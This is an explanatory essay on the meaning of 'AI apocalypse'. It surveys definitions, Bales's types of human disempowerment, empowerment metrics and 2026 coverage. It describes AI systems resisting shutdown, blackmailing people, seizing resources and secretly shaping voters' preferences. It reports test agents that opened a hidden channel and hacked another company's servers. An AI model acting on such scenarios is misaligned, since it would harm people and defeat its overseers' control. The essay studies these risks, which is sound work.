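# What "AI apocalypse" means: the replacement of humans and the loss of human influence over Earth

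## What does "AI apocalypse" mean?

"AI apocalypse" is a popular name for a future in which artificial intelligence (AI) ends human life, human civilisation, or human control of the planet. Journalists, bloggers and film fans use the phrase more than researchers do, and they do not agree on what would count as one. Researchers with the same worries tend to write about "AI takeover" or "existential risk", which means a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.

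On the website BedeutungOnline, a journalist explains words in current German use. His entry *What is an AI apocalypse?* defines the term as a future in which "humans are replaced by artificial intelligences and lose their influence on Earth". The entry is undated, but a remark about the AI tools freely available in the summer of 2023 places it in that year.

### Two claims in one sentence

By this definition, an AI apocalypse means that AI systems replace humans and that humans lose their influence over Earth. Either can happen without the other, which is easy to miss because they happen together in most stories.

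The replacement of humans and the loss of human influence over Earth can happen separately. Machines could do every paid job, from surgery to bricklaying, while people still owned the machines, elected the governments that regulated them and could have them switched off. AI would then have replaced humans as workers, but humans would still run the planet. A faulty AI system could also set off a nuclear war, after which the few thousand survivors went back to subsistence farming. In that case, humans would have lost nearly all their influence over Earth without anything replacing them.

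How closely the replacement of humans is tied to the loss of human influence depends on the role AI takes over. If AI systems replace people as decision-makers in ministries, boardrooms and courts, people lose influence almost automatically, since making decisions is a large part of having influence. Replacing people as workers may or may not have the same effect. BedeutungOnline does not specify which role AI would take over.

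The wording also leaves other things open. It doesn't require anyone to die, and it doesn't specify how fast the replacement happens or whether humans could ever regain their position. "Are replaced by" also doesn't specify who does the replacing. The, phrase would cover an AI that seized people's posts, as well as many employers and civil servants who handed the posts over because the machines were cheaper.

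Brian Aldiss's short story *Neanderthal Planet* (1969) is one of fiction's clearest examples of humans surviving but losing their influence over Earth. The AIs of his future Manhattan find people primitive and dull. They keep the remaining 19,940 people on a reserve and mostly ignore them, and these people have no say in anything beyond it.

BedeutungOnline's own three scenarios fit the definition to different degrees. In the first, AI systems that have become conscious and far more capable than people outsmart them and block every attempt at a shutdown. This scenario comes closest, but it ends at the failed shutdown, so it is unclear whether the machines then govern or merely keep running. In the second, computer-controlled weapons destroy the infrastructure of whole continents, and AI systems develop biological agents in the cyberwar that follows. Humans lose a great deal in this scenario,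 but AI does not clearly take over their role.

The third scenario does not meet the replacement part of the definition, because nothing takes humans' place. AI-controlled systems spread fake news, videos and photos that stir up hatred, leading to something like civil war and the collapse of civilisation. The author describes this as man destroying himself.

The author also departs from his definition in the same passage, moving on to AI that could wipe out humanity, which is yet another outcome.

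### The older, looser word

The blend "AI-pocalypse" is older than BedeutungOnline's definition and much vaguer. Word Spy, an online dictionary of new words, defines it as "a disaster caused by an advanced artificial intelligence", which is broad enough to include a severe power cut.

Word Spy's earliest citation, from May 2012, comes from a gaming forum. A user discussing the Japanese science-fiction series *Ghost in the Shell* wrote that many films and series have "something of an A.I.pocalypse", usually with a human agenda or sabotage behind it. The next citation is from that December, when people online were joking about a doomsday due on the 21st. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, supposed a 5% chance of superhuman AI within ten years, with four in five of those cases coming to a "Bad End" deserving the name. Together, these figures give a 4% chance of a Bad End,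 though it is unclear what counts as one.

The remaining citation is the serious one. John Danaher, in *The Singularity* (2012), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, wanted to break up the debate about the "technological singularity", the point at which someone creates machines more intelligent than humans. He split it into three theses that people could argue about separately:

- The Explosion Thesis: each AI builds a more intelligent successor, up to some limit of intelligence or resources.
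- The Unfriendliness Thesis: any AI above human level will very probably have goals opposed to ours, or act against ours.
- The Inevitability Thesis, in its strong form: nobody can prevent the creation of an unfriendly AI that has the ability to realise its goals.

Put the three together, Danaher wrote, and they seem to imply the AI-pocalypse, in which superhuman AIs "take over and do something very bad". The something could be enslaving the human population, exterminating it, destroying the world, or other horrors. He added that the precise form was not important. (He also had a word for the opposite outcome, "AI-topia", which awaits those who think more intelligence brings more virtue.)

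That was fair enough for his purpose, since he wanted to know whether the subject deserved attention at all. But the precise form matters a lot to anyone trying to define the outcome. If AIs enslave humans, the humans survive and keep working, so AI has replaced them as rulers but not as workers. If AIs exterminate humans, humans lose everything at once. If AIs destroy the world, there may be nothing left for the AIs to run.

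Unlike BedeutungOnline's definition, Danaher's also requires an active takeover followed by a terrible act. If humans gradually became irrelevant under polite, competent machines, the outcome would meet BedeutungOnline's definition but not Danaher's.

Wikipedia's article on a related term, *AI takeover*, shows the same uncertainty about what the bad outcome is. In February 2024, it described a scenario in which AI becomes "the dominant form of intelligence on Earth" and programs or robots take control of the planet from humans. By March 2026, the opening instead described a "fictional or hypothetical future event" in which autonomous AI systems "acquire the capability to override human decision-making". They might do so through economic manipulation, control of infrastructure or direct intervention, and the result would be de facto government by AI.

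The older wording is mainly about which kind of mind ranks highest. The newer wording is about decisions, which brings it closer to influence, but it depends on a capability that a system might never use. An AI that could overrule every parliament on Earth but left them all alone would satisfy the first half of the 2026 sentence and fail the second.

Both versions also list the replacement of the entire human workforce as a possible scenario. This stretches the word "takeover", which suggests that somebody takes something. It is clearer to keep the word for cases in which AI systems disempower humanity by actively seizing power. Mass automation might lead to the same loss of influence without any such seizure.

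### What kind of AI?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as running programs or sending messages, with little human direction at each step. A chatbot that only answers one question hardly counts as an agent. During a test at the AI company OpenAI in the summer of 2026, agents found an unexpected way to communicate with one another, got onto the internet and spent days hacking into another company's servers.

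In *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Ruby Thelot takes two more terms for a system's capability from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches the versatility of the human mind over a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. A superintelligence far exceeds what all of humanity could do together. Danaher borrows a shorthand for levels of capability from the philosopher David Chalmers: "AI" for human level, "AI+" for anything above it, and "AI++" for vastly above it.

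News reports often blur the two. A wire story of September 2026, Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*, presents AGI as another name for superintelligence. The difference matters here, because a machine about as able as a good office worker could replace the office worker, while it is much less obvious that it could outwit a government. (A million copies of it might.)

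Intelligence also differs from influence. Danaher pointed out that if "power" means the capacity to act in the real world, a highly intelligent machine could have none, and people who hope to isolate advanced AI are relying on this. BedeutungOnline's definition concerns the position that AI systems come to occupy, regardless of how intelligent they had to be to reach it, and does not mention superintelligence.

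An AI system is misaligned when its goals differ from what people intended or would accept. The standard example is Bostrom's paper-clip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible, and which turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paper-clip factories. *Will malign AI agents control the future?*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes a scenario in which AI systems have goals that conflict with what people want. These systems outdo humans at many economically valuable tasks, including strategy, which lets them take control of the future. AI Impacts calls this the most discussed AI *extinction* scenario, but one of the routes it lists is the accumulation of social and economic power, which need not kill anyone.

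### Revelation and robot wars

"Apocalypse" comes from a Greek word for uncovering, and the Book of Revelation takes its name from it. In the religious sense an apocalypse is a catastrophe with something on the far side: judgement, then a new heaven and a new earth. Thelot finds that pattern all over the talk about AI. He lays out six stages that recur in stories of this type:

1. a corrupt present
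2. a prophecy
3. a time of trials
4. a moment when humanity's survival hangs in the balance
5. a rescue from above
6. utopia

In the AI version, the trials are lost jobs and social upheaval, the mortal danger is a misaligned superintelligence, and the saviour is the researcher who solves alignment. Natasha Lennard sees the same parallel and objects to it. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), she treats "AI apocalypse" and "AI redemption" as a false choice that draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons.

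BedeutungOnline's definition keeps a small part of this pattern. An asteroid strike leaves only rubble, whereas replacement means that a new order follows the old one. But the comfort is gone, because the new order has no place that humans have earned.

Thelot goes further and concludes that warnings about AI should concern policymakers less, and are more interesting as an expression of old, repressed anxieties. He cites a list of more than 200 dated predictions of the end of the world. That record is a good reason to be skeptical when someone names a year, but it can't show that a particular machine is unable to do a particular thing. People told stories about flying for thousands of years, and those stories had no bearing on whether aeroplanes would work.

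In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), Philip Ball makes a narrower complaint. He argues that the AI industry sets the terms of the debate by drawing on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines, and that interviewers accept its estimates of doom without asking where they come from. Danaher made a similar point in 2012, when he remarked that a dose of "AI-pocalypticism" among researchers was useful for fundraising. Both points are reasons to check the estimates, but they don't show what the estimates should be.

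Because of fiction, people associate the phrase with a war against machines. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers rise up and kill most of humanity. *The Terminator* (1984) is the best-known version of the idea. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, lists the resulting fears: machines turn against us, replace us as the dominant "life" form, become our overlords, or perhaps wipe us out. It argues that these fears misunderstand AI, but it distinguishes mach ​ines ruling humans from machines wiping them out, which a good deal of later coverage does not.

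The definition requires neither hatred nor consciousness, because replacement and loss of influence concern who does the work, who makes the decisions and whose choices have effects. A trading program with no inner life can still move a market. If the machines were conscious, that might change how bad the outcome was, but not whether it had happened. The paper-clip maximiser destroys people because they are in its way or made of useful material, not because it hates them. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), the robots' directive is to serve people and guard them from harm. They follow it so thoroughly that they manipulate humans into giving up every pursuit with the slightest risk, and humans lose their influence without a war.

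Tabloid versions tend to portray AI as hating humans. *Cum ar putea Apocalipsa AI să distrugă omenirea?* ("How could the AI apocalypse destroy humanity?"), a Romanian retelling of a *Daily Mail* feature, opens by saying that computers will soon see humans as enemies to destroy. In the story that follows, however, the trouble starts when a data-centre system with two conflicting objectives, to protect its data and to keep its services running, locks the staff out because their interference might slow the repair.

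### The word in autumn 2026

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". In the coverage that followed, "AI apocalypse" mostly meant human extinction. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) uses "apocalypse" to mean AI killing all humans, possibly within ten years.

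A few weeks later, Czech Television's ČT24 used the same word for something far smaller. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, describes how AI companies are preparing for the aftermath of a disaster. ČT24's account of the report, *Lídři v oblasti AI čekají na „AIpokalypsu". Obávají se hněvu veřejnosti* ("AI leaders await the 'AIpocalypse'. They fear the public's anger"), applies "AIpokalypsa" to the disaster itself. The most likely form is a cyberattack that cuts people off from their banks, the internet, or even electricity and water. Industry insiders expect a major incident within six to twelve months.

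An attack like that could kill people, and it would count as an AI-pocalypse under Word Spy's definition. It would not count under BedeutungOnline's, because people would still have enough influence over Earth to restrict the AI industry. The executives fear a public backlash after such an attack. According to Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident*, another summary of Curi's reporting, the responses under discussion range from a pause in advanced AI development to a ban on superintelligence.

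## What influence would humans lose?

Humans could lose one kind of influence over Earth and keep others. A public that can get superintelligence banned has influence, as does a dictator with a large army and, to a much smaller degree, anyone who can choose what to grow in a garden. "Humans lose their influence on Earth" could therefore describe several quite different futures.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) tries to distinguish these futures. He considers only takeovers in which AI systems actively seize power, leaving aside a small group of people using AI to rule everyone else and a world that AI has made too complicated for anyone to steer. Most arguments about takeover, he writes, aim to show that AI systems could gain vast power. But machines might gain power without humans losing any. Bales therefore assumes that AI systems do seek and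 acquire a lot of power, which he has some doubts about, and asks what would then happen to people.

### Power over people and power to do things

The usual definition of power over a person comes from Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957). *Studying Power*, a page on the website Who Rules America, quotes Dahl as saying that A has power over B to the extent that A can make B do something B otherwise wouldn't. The page also gives Max Weber's older definition, in which people have power if they have a chance of getting their way even when others resist.

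Being under someone's power isn't always bad for you. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which a basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but the players have agreed to this and they get better at basketball. It would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them.

Power to do things, unlike power over people, is the capacity to take a broad range of actions. Bales takes this notion from Hanna Pitkin and Peter Morriss. A healthy hermit with good tools and fertile land has plenty of power to do things, but power over nobody. A prison guard who can't afford to quit has a lot of power over other people and not much power to do anything else.

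### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

Bales uses these two notions to describe three kinds of human disempowerment.

*Domination* is being subject to someone's illegitimate power. Bales mostly stays neutral on what makes power illegitimate, but one factor is whether the powerful party could act against your interests or ignore them. On a view he takes from Philip Pettit, that ability is enough, so a master who never gives an order still dominates. The AI in the first section, which could overrule every parliament but never did, would dominate people in this sense. Bales thinks powerful AI would fairly clearly bring about this potential kind of domination, so he concentrates on the active kind, in which AI systems use their illegitimate power over people.

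Active domination can happen without much else going wrong. For example, an AI system could get the medical records of several thousand people and blackmail them into running errands for it. The victims would do things they would otherwise refuse to do, but they would still have homes, friends and careers, and human governments would still run their countries.

*Incapacitation* is losing the capacity to build a good day-to-day life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships and doing something meaningful. For example, AI-run companies might outbid a poor region for its water and electricity until the people there can no longer farm or heat their homes. Those people would be incapacitated even though no machine gives them orders and a human parliament could stop the sales.

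*Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. In Bales's example, humans keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation the size of the galaxy. The humans live well and nobody orders them about, but they have no say in nearly everything that happens. The AI systems might leave Earth to humans because they care about people a little, or because humans have weapons so destructive that attacking them isn't worth the risk.

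Disenfranchisement is the closest of Bales's categories to a "loss of influence over Earth", but it doesn't always involve one. In the galaxy example, humans are disenfranchised but keep their influence over Earth, so it wouldn't count as an AI apocalypse. To count, the disenfranchisement would have to happen on Earth, with AI systems deciding how people use the land, which laws apply and whether there is a war. Bales briefly mentions a similar case, a mixed society of humans and AI systems in which the AI systems have most of the control. He adds that once such a society existed, it might even be just for the AI systems to have more say, if they had moral status and far outnumbered humans. That wouldn't mean anyone should want to create such a society.

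Bales defines disenfranchisement for humanity as a whole. If a single human dictator decided everything, humanity would keep its influence by this definition, even though billions of people had none. "Humans lose their influence" could therefore mean that no human has any or that most humans don't, and these outcomes call for different kinds of prevention. An AI system that obeys its owner perfectly helps prevent the first outcome, but it could also help a dictator take influence away from everyone else.

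### Why AI gaining power needn't mean humans losing it

There is a simple argument that a takeover of this kind must be bad for human power:

1. Whenever one party gains power, another party loses it.
2. AI systems will gain power.
3. So others will lose power, and humans will probably be among them.

Bales finds this argument invalid because "power" changes its meaning between the premises. The first premise is true of domination, since nobody can dominate without someone to dominate, but false of power to do things. A researcher who develops a cure for cancer becomes rich and can do more than before, and the patients who recover can also do more.

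The usual case for the second premise concerns only power to do things. It relies on the instrumental convergence thesis, the idea that some resources, such as money, computers and energy, are useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek them. Bales adopts Joe Carlsmith's definition of power as the type of thing that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. An AI system could gain a good deal of this kind of power without taking anything from anyone, for instance by inventing a better mining technique and selling it.

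(Bales talks about power having a "dual nature" and avoids the more familiar "zero-sum". For power to be zero-sum, gains and losses would have to add up to zero on a common scale, and it is not obvious that there is one.)

Leonard Dung gives a different argument for disempowerment in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. He claims that disempowering humanity would be useful for a large range of misaligned goals, so AI systems with such goals will try to do it. If they are capable of it and try by 2100, humanity will be disempowered by then. His argument doesn't assume that one party's gain in power is always another's loss. But it depends heavily on when disempowering people would be useful to an AI system, which much of Bales's paper examines.

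### When would AI systems want to rule people?

Bales repairs the simple argument in two ways, one of which is to show that AI systems would seek power over people to achieve their other goals.

He sees two reasons why AI systems might rule people. They could use people's labour, and they could stop people from shutting them down or building competitors. Whether this amounted to domination would depend on one's view of legitimacy. If power over people is only acceptable when the holder uses it in order to benefit them, an AI system pursuing its own goals would dominate people even if they happened to benefit. If it is enough that people benefit, an AI system that hired them at good wages might not dominate anyone.

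The argument only works for AI systems in what Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone", where they are capable enough to rule people but not so capable that they have no reason to. Systems beyond the zone can do all the work better themselves and have nothing to fear from an angry public. If the zone exists and AI capabilities grow gradually, AI will pass through it at some point. It may not exist, though, since any system able to rule humans might already be too capable to need them. AI might also pass through the zone quickly, in which case AI systems could rule people for a while and then no longer have a reason to.

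To have a reason to attack people, an AI system would also have to gain more from force than from trade. War is expensive even for the winner, and countries often buy what they want from each other instead. An AI system that attacked people would risk retaliation from them and from other AI systems helping them. Trade might therefore be the better way to get human labour and keep humans from becoming a threat.

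How well trade would protect people may depend on the number of advanced AI systems. Bales cites research by Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, which found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, while trade with many partners can make it more likely because no single partner is indispensable. By analogy, an AI system would have the strongest reason to keep the peace with humans if it had nobody else to trade with. But if there were only one advanced AI, humans would have no powerful allies against it. It's hard to say which effect would be larger.

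Trading with AI wouldn't guarantee that people kept their power. Critics have accused both the Bretton Woods institutions and China's Belt and Road Initiative of using economic ties to control other countries, and an AI system could use them to control people. Bales accepts this but points out that it complicates the argument for disempowerment, because its proponents must then explain why trade with AI would cause people to lose power.

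How much influence humans would lose also depends a lot on the scope of the AI systems' goals. A stock-trading system with a narrow goal, such as advising on one trade within the next minute, has little use for control of civilisation. A system with a broad goal, such as making as much money as possible with no limit on when or how, could always use more labour and might treat even minor human interference as a threat to eliminate. Power over people could therefore lead to incapacitation and disenfranchisement as well as domination.

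Bales notes that AI systems with narrow goals might still take over if doing so were easy enough. They could sign a binding contract to do it together and then use their control to serve every member's goal. He thinks this would require very strong assumptions about how powerful the systems were and how well they could coordinate.

### Competition for resources

Bales's other repaired argument is about resources, and it doesn't require AI systems to rule anyone. Gaining power to do things often involves acquiring land, energy, factories and raw materials. Some ways of acquiring them, such as the new mining technique, make everyone richer. But theft is sometimes easier, and even an honest buyer can leave too little for others when supply is limited.

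The extreme case is the paper-clip maximiser. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that people consist of atoms that the AI "can use for something else". An AI system could take what people need to live even if they were no threat to it and had nothing to offer, much as a construction company can destroy an ants' nest on a building site without fearing the ants.

A system with a modest goal needs only modest resources. A system has a reason to take nearly everything only if its goal is broad, so that it could always achieve it a bit more fully. Bales mentions one exception. A very large number of systems with modest goals might together do what none of them would do alone, as locusts strip a field.

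AI systems could also harm people through how they used their new power. They could make the world less hospitable to humans or steer civilisation in directions that no human chose. They could do this without giving anyone orders, just as a person who dams a river changes the lives of everyone downstream.

Bales concludes that AI gaining power could disempower humans in various ways, but that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI. He thinks the case for disempowerment is relatively strong if AI systems are far more capable than people, have very broad goals and pursue power without limit, as Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine. But he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative and leaves the question open.

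That was in April 2024, and some of his conditions concern capabilities that have changed a lot since then, but the structure of the argument doesn't depend on the date. More capable systems make it easier to believe that AI could win a struggle with humans, but they don't show that its goals would be broad, or that it would gain more from force than from trade. Extra capability could even take AI out of the Goldilocks zone, which would weaken the argument from ruling people but not the argument from resources.

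### What if AI shapes what people want?

In the cases so far, AI systems have stopped people from getting what they want. The sociologist Steven Lukes pointed out that power can also shape what people want. If you can influence what others believe and prefer, you can get them to do what suits you without threats, and they will feel they are doing as they please.

Suppose that for ten years, the AI companions most people talked to every day made human judges look slow and corrupt, because the systems behind them were trying to take over the courts. A referendum then asked whether AI systems should run the courts. Nine in ten voters said yes, officials counted the votes honestly, and the courts changed hands. Did the voters have influence over the result?

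In one sense, the voters did decide to hand the courts to AI systems, since the courts would have stayed in human hands if they had voted no. But they controlled the outcome only as a thermostat controls the heating, while the person who sets it decides how warm the room will be. The AI systems had spent ten years persuading people, and with different aims they would have produced a different vote. Even if people had started out with different opinions about judges, that persuasion might have brought them to the same vote.

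Shaping what people want doesn't by itself take away their influence. Parents, teachers, priests and advertisers all do it, and if it were enough to cancel people's influence, nobody would ever have had any. It matters more whether people can find out how they came to have a wish and drop it if they dislike the answer. It also matters whether they hear from others who are pushing in a different direction. Parents and advertisers often disagree with one another, but a few AI systems that talked to billions of people might not.

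Bales doesn't count AI power over people's beliefs and preferences as disenfranchisement, though he says it raises similar issues. This definition seems too narrow for deciding who has influence over Earth. If AI systems can determine what people want, and people can't notice or resist, then their votes only carry out the AI systems' decisions. Humans would then have lost their influence even though all their institutions still worked, and nobody could detect the loss by checking whether people got what they voted for.

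### Measuring influence in bits

A numerical measure of someone's influence would be useful, if only to see whether it is going down. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed one in *Empowerment* while looking for a general rule for adaptive behaviour in animals and robots. They noticed that sugar is good for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person for much the same reason, which is that each opens up more options. Similarly, players of the board game Othello tend to do better when they have more possible moves.

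Counting possible actions isn't enough, because several actions may have the same result, and one action may have different results on different occasions. So the researchers measure how much an agent's actions can determine what the agent perceives afterwards. "Empowerment" is the largest possible mutual information between its actions, A, and its later situation, S:

$$\text{empowerment} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S), \qquad I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

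H(S) is the uncertainty about the later situation before you know what the agent did, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once you know. Their difference is how much you learn about the later situation from knowing the action. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could mix its actions, p(a), so the number describes what the agent could do rather than what it actually does.

Suppose you have eight buttons, and each reliably leads to a different outcome. The maximum comes from pressing all eight equally often. An observer who doesn't know which button you pressed then faces eight equally likely outcomes, an uncertainty of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Once the observer knows the button, no uncertainty is left. Your empowerment is therefore 3 − 0 = 3 bits.

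If a machine disables six of the buttons, two outcomes remain and your empowerment falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If only one outcome is left, your empowerment is zero, however many buttons lead to it. Empowerment also depends on how reliable the buttons are. If each of your two remaining buttons gives the other one's outcome one time in ten, you have about 0.53 bits. If the outcome is random and doesn't depend on which button you press, you have zero bits, even if all eight buttons do something.

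William Riker discusses a similar older idea in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964): someone whose actions can't narrow the range of outcomes has no control over the future. Empowerment provides a unit for measuring that control.

Klyubin and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated creature that moved around a grid for four steps at a time. A source in the middle gave off a signal, and the creature could sense which of up to 20 nearby points had the strongest signal. An evolutionary algorithm searched for the layout of sensing points that gave the highest empowerment. The creature had more influence when it started close to the source, where the best sensors reached 4.32 bits, or 20 distinguishable results. From the farthest starting point, they reached only 2.81 bits, or seven results, although the creature could make exactly the same moves.

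Empowerment has serious gaps as a measure of human influence. It ignores whether the outcomes matter. Klyubin and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a creature that lives in total darkness and can produce a flash that it can see. The flash adds to the creature's empowerment whether or not it is useful. Similarly, people on a reserve who can choose among eight flavours of ice cream have 3 bits of empowerment from that choice, while a president who can only choose whether to start a nuclear war has 1 bit from that decision.

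The measure also leaves out any result that the agent never perceives. That is convenient for a robot, but many decisions that shape civilisation have their main effects after the people who made them are dead. It applies to one agent at a time, so it can't be used to measure how influence is divided within a society.

### Whose options count?

An AI system that is trying to help one person can still reduce other people's influence. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps booking the best meeting rooms for a manager. The assistant has no goal of hindering the rest of the team, but they find it harder and harder to meet.

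To study this, they built small grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an AI assistant that could move boxes to clear or block paths. They trained the assistant only to increase the user's empowerment, then compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated worlds.

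More capable assistants did not always do more harm, and results on the same layout varied a lot with the assistant's objective. The simulated people in these toy worlds never adapt to what the assistant does, so the percentages don't measure how often this would happen in an office. But the simulations do show how one party's gain in power to do things can come at another's expense, as in Bales's argument about resources, without anyone intending it.

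Yang and colleagues also explain why they measure influence and not just which situations remain possible. A bystander might still end up in all the same places as before, but only because somebody else's actions took it there. An older measure, based on which places are reachable, would show no loss. Similarly, people whom AI systems house, feed and entertain may have lives as varied as ever, even though they have no part in making them so.

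*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes a measure that would let an AI system look after the power of many people at once. For every goal a person might have, the AI estimates the probability that the person would achieve it, given their limited knowledge, their mistakes and other people's behaviour. It then squares these probabilities, adds them up and takes the logarithm to base 2. Someone who can achieve any one of eight goals for certain has 3 bits of power, as before.

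Squaring matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose you can choose between two coin tosses, each with two prizes of its own, so that you can get any one of the four prizes with probability one half. Klyubin's measure gives you 1 bit, the same as for two certain prizes, because your choice still determines which coin you toss. Heitzig and Potham's measure gives you log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

The measure also accounts for people getting confused by too many options. Klyubin's empowerment, by contrast, never goes down when you add options, so a robot that maximised it would offer as many as it could. In a newer version of the work, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) calculate the best length for a menu when the person choosing from it sometimes picks the wrong item. Beyond that length, the extra mistakes outweigh the benefit of more choice.

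To combine the scores of several people, they use a formula that gives great weight to whoever has the least power. In the 2026 version, if the weight on inequality is set as in the 2025 one, the total for a group at any given moment is

$$-\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-W_h}$$

where W is each person's power in bits. Two people with 1 bit each get a total of −log₂(½ + ½) = 0. Now take away one person's last choice, which leaves them with 0 bits, and give the other person a million options, or about 20 bits. The total comes out slightly below 0. No gain for the powerful person can make up for the other's loss. A world in which a few people with obedient AI systems had nearly all the options would therefore score badly, although in Bales's terms humanity would not be disenfranchised.

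The only test so far was a small one, in a grid world with one robot and one simulated human behind a locked door. Although the robot wasn't told where the human wanted to go, it learned in all five training runs to fetch the key, open the door and step aside.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge some odd consequences of maximising human power. A robot with that goal would usually let people pause it but would disable the button that destroyed it, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. It might also give people false beliefs about each other if that helped them achieve more. The formula also handles changes in population badly. Each person included in the sum lowers the total a little, so if the sum covered only living people, the score would rise whenever someone died. The 2026 paper acknowledges that problems of population ethics are likely to come up on a large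 scale.

The measure does not capture Lukes's kind of power either. It adds up what a person could achieve across all the goals they might have, regardless of which goals they do have. An AI system that changed what everyone wanted, and nothing else, would leave every score unchanged.

The measure also scores each person separately, while disenfranchisement happens to humanity as a whole. A single voter can rarely change the result of a national election, so someone who moves from a democracy to a country with rigged elections loses almost nothing by this measure. But when a country's elections become rigged, its electorate loses the ability to choose the government. In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest measuring the power of groups by the goals their members can achieve together, which would capture this loss.

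## In what sense would humans be replaced?

In an AI apocalypse, AI systems take the place of humans. They could take over people's jobs, their decisions, or humanity's position as the dominant species on the planet. This is more specific than humans losing influence over Earth, which could happen without anyone else gaining it.

### Jobs, decisions and dominance

The roboticist Hans Moravec described how AI could take every job without people losing much else. In Dike Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec proposed taxing companies to pay pensions to workers displaced by automation. The retirement age would gradually fall until it reached birth. "We will retire the entire human race", he said, while robots ran the industries that supported it. A government that can tax those industries and set the pension age still has plenty of influence over Earth, so this wouldn't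 be an AI apocalypse.

Replacement in decision-making comes closer to a loss of human influence, but it matters whether people can take the decisions back. Many parliaments let a central bank set interest rates, and they could repeal the law that allows it. Forethought, a research organisation, sets out the case for handing far more decisions to AI systems, on the grounds that they will decide much better than people on a range of important subjects. It also argues for AI systems that revise their values through careful philosophy, because a world that locked in roughly today's human values would probably miss out on almost all possible value. Such systems would choose the values behind decisions as well as make the decisions. People would have lost their influence, rather than delegated it, if they could no longer overrule these systems.

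One group can dominate another without taking over its role. Wolves still choose when to hunt and where to dig a den, but humans decide whether there is a forest. AI systems could become dominant in the same way, by building an economy so large that it determined what happened to the land, the water and the climate, even if human mayors stayed in office.

An AI apocalypse, by definition, requires AI systems to replace humans as the dominant intelligent beings on Earth. Losing control over the most important decisions would be sufficient for this if people couldn't reverse the loss. Losing jobs is neither necessary nor sufficient. AI systems don't have to become the only intelligent beings on Earth, since people could live on under them.

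A story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes all three kinds of replacement. Language models take over business correspondence, and humanoid robots become common as assistants and then as friends. Some countries give robots legal rights. Human politicians all but promise to rubber-stamp the advice of their AI advisers, until AI systems can run for office themselves. In 2030, unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons, and humans soon become a minority of both consumers and voters.

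Farming then becomes less profitable than covering the fields with solar panels. People protest, but they have no economic or political power, and within a few years most of those who remain starve or die from other side effects of the machine economy. Nobody set out to kill humanity. (The machines do kill some violent protesters as pests, but that isn't what causes the mass death.)

In this story, the AI apocalypse happens before the famine. Once humans are a small minority of voters and own almost nothing, they have lost their influence and been replaced by AI systems, although billions may still be alive. If the machines had kept the farms going out of kindness and nobody had died, it would still have been an AI apocalypse.

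### Replacement and extinction

Whether humans survive is a separate question from whether AI takes their place as the dominant beings on Earth, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | AI takes humans' place | AI doesn't take humans' place |
|---|---|---|
| Humans survive | AI systems run the farms, courts and armies. People live comfortably in cities whose laws they can't change. | Machines do nearly all paid work, but elected governments tax the owners and can shut the machines down. |
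| Humans die out | Solar panels cover the last fields and people starve, while factories go on building machines for other machines. | Terrorists use AI to design a virus that kills everyone. The power stations stop soon afterwards, and so do the computers. |

An outcome is an AI apocalypse under this definition only if AI takes humans' place. The virus doesn't count because nothing replaces us, even though it kills everyone and AI helped to cause it. The comfortable cities do count, although most people would much rather live in one than die of the virus. The definition therefore can't be used to rank outcomes by how bad they are, and someone who worked only to prevent an AI apocalypse in this sense would ignore one of the worst things AI could do.

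It is also unclear how much machines must do to count as having replaced us. To replace humans as the dominant beings, AI would at least have to keep itself going and control a good part of what happens on Earth. In one essay on extinction, the philosopher Émile Torres uses a much broader definition, calling a successor "anything that succeeds or comes after us". Taken literally, that would include a solar-powered machine that kept running for a few years after humans died out.

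### What counts as human extinction?

Humans are extinct when no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. However, according to the paper *'Humanity'*, the scientific meaning of "human" covers the whole genus *Homo*, so the Neanderthals were humans who died out.

Definitions of extinction also differ on whether it has to be permanent. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, gives a minimal definition by which humanity is extinct if it existed at one time and doesn't at some later time. If the last person died and an AI system grew new people from frozen embryos a thousand years later, humans would have gone extinct and come back under this definition. They would never have been extinct under the more common definition, which requires a species to disappear forever.

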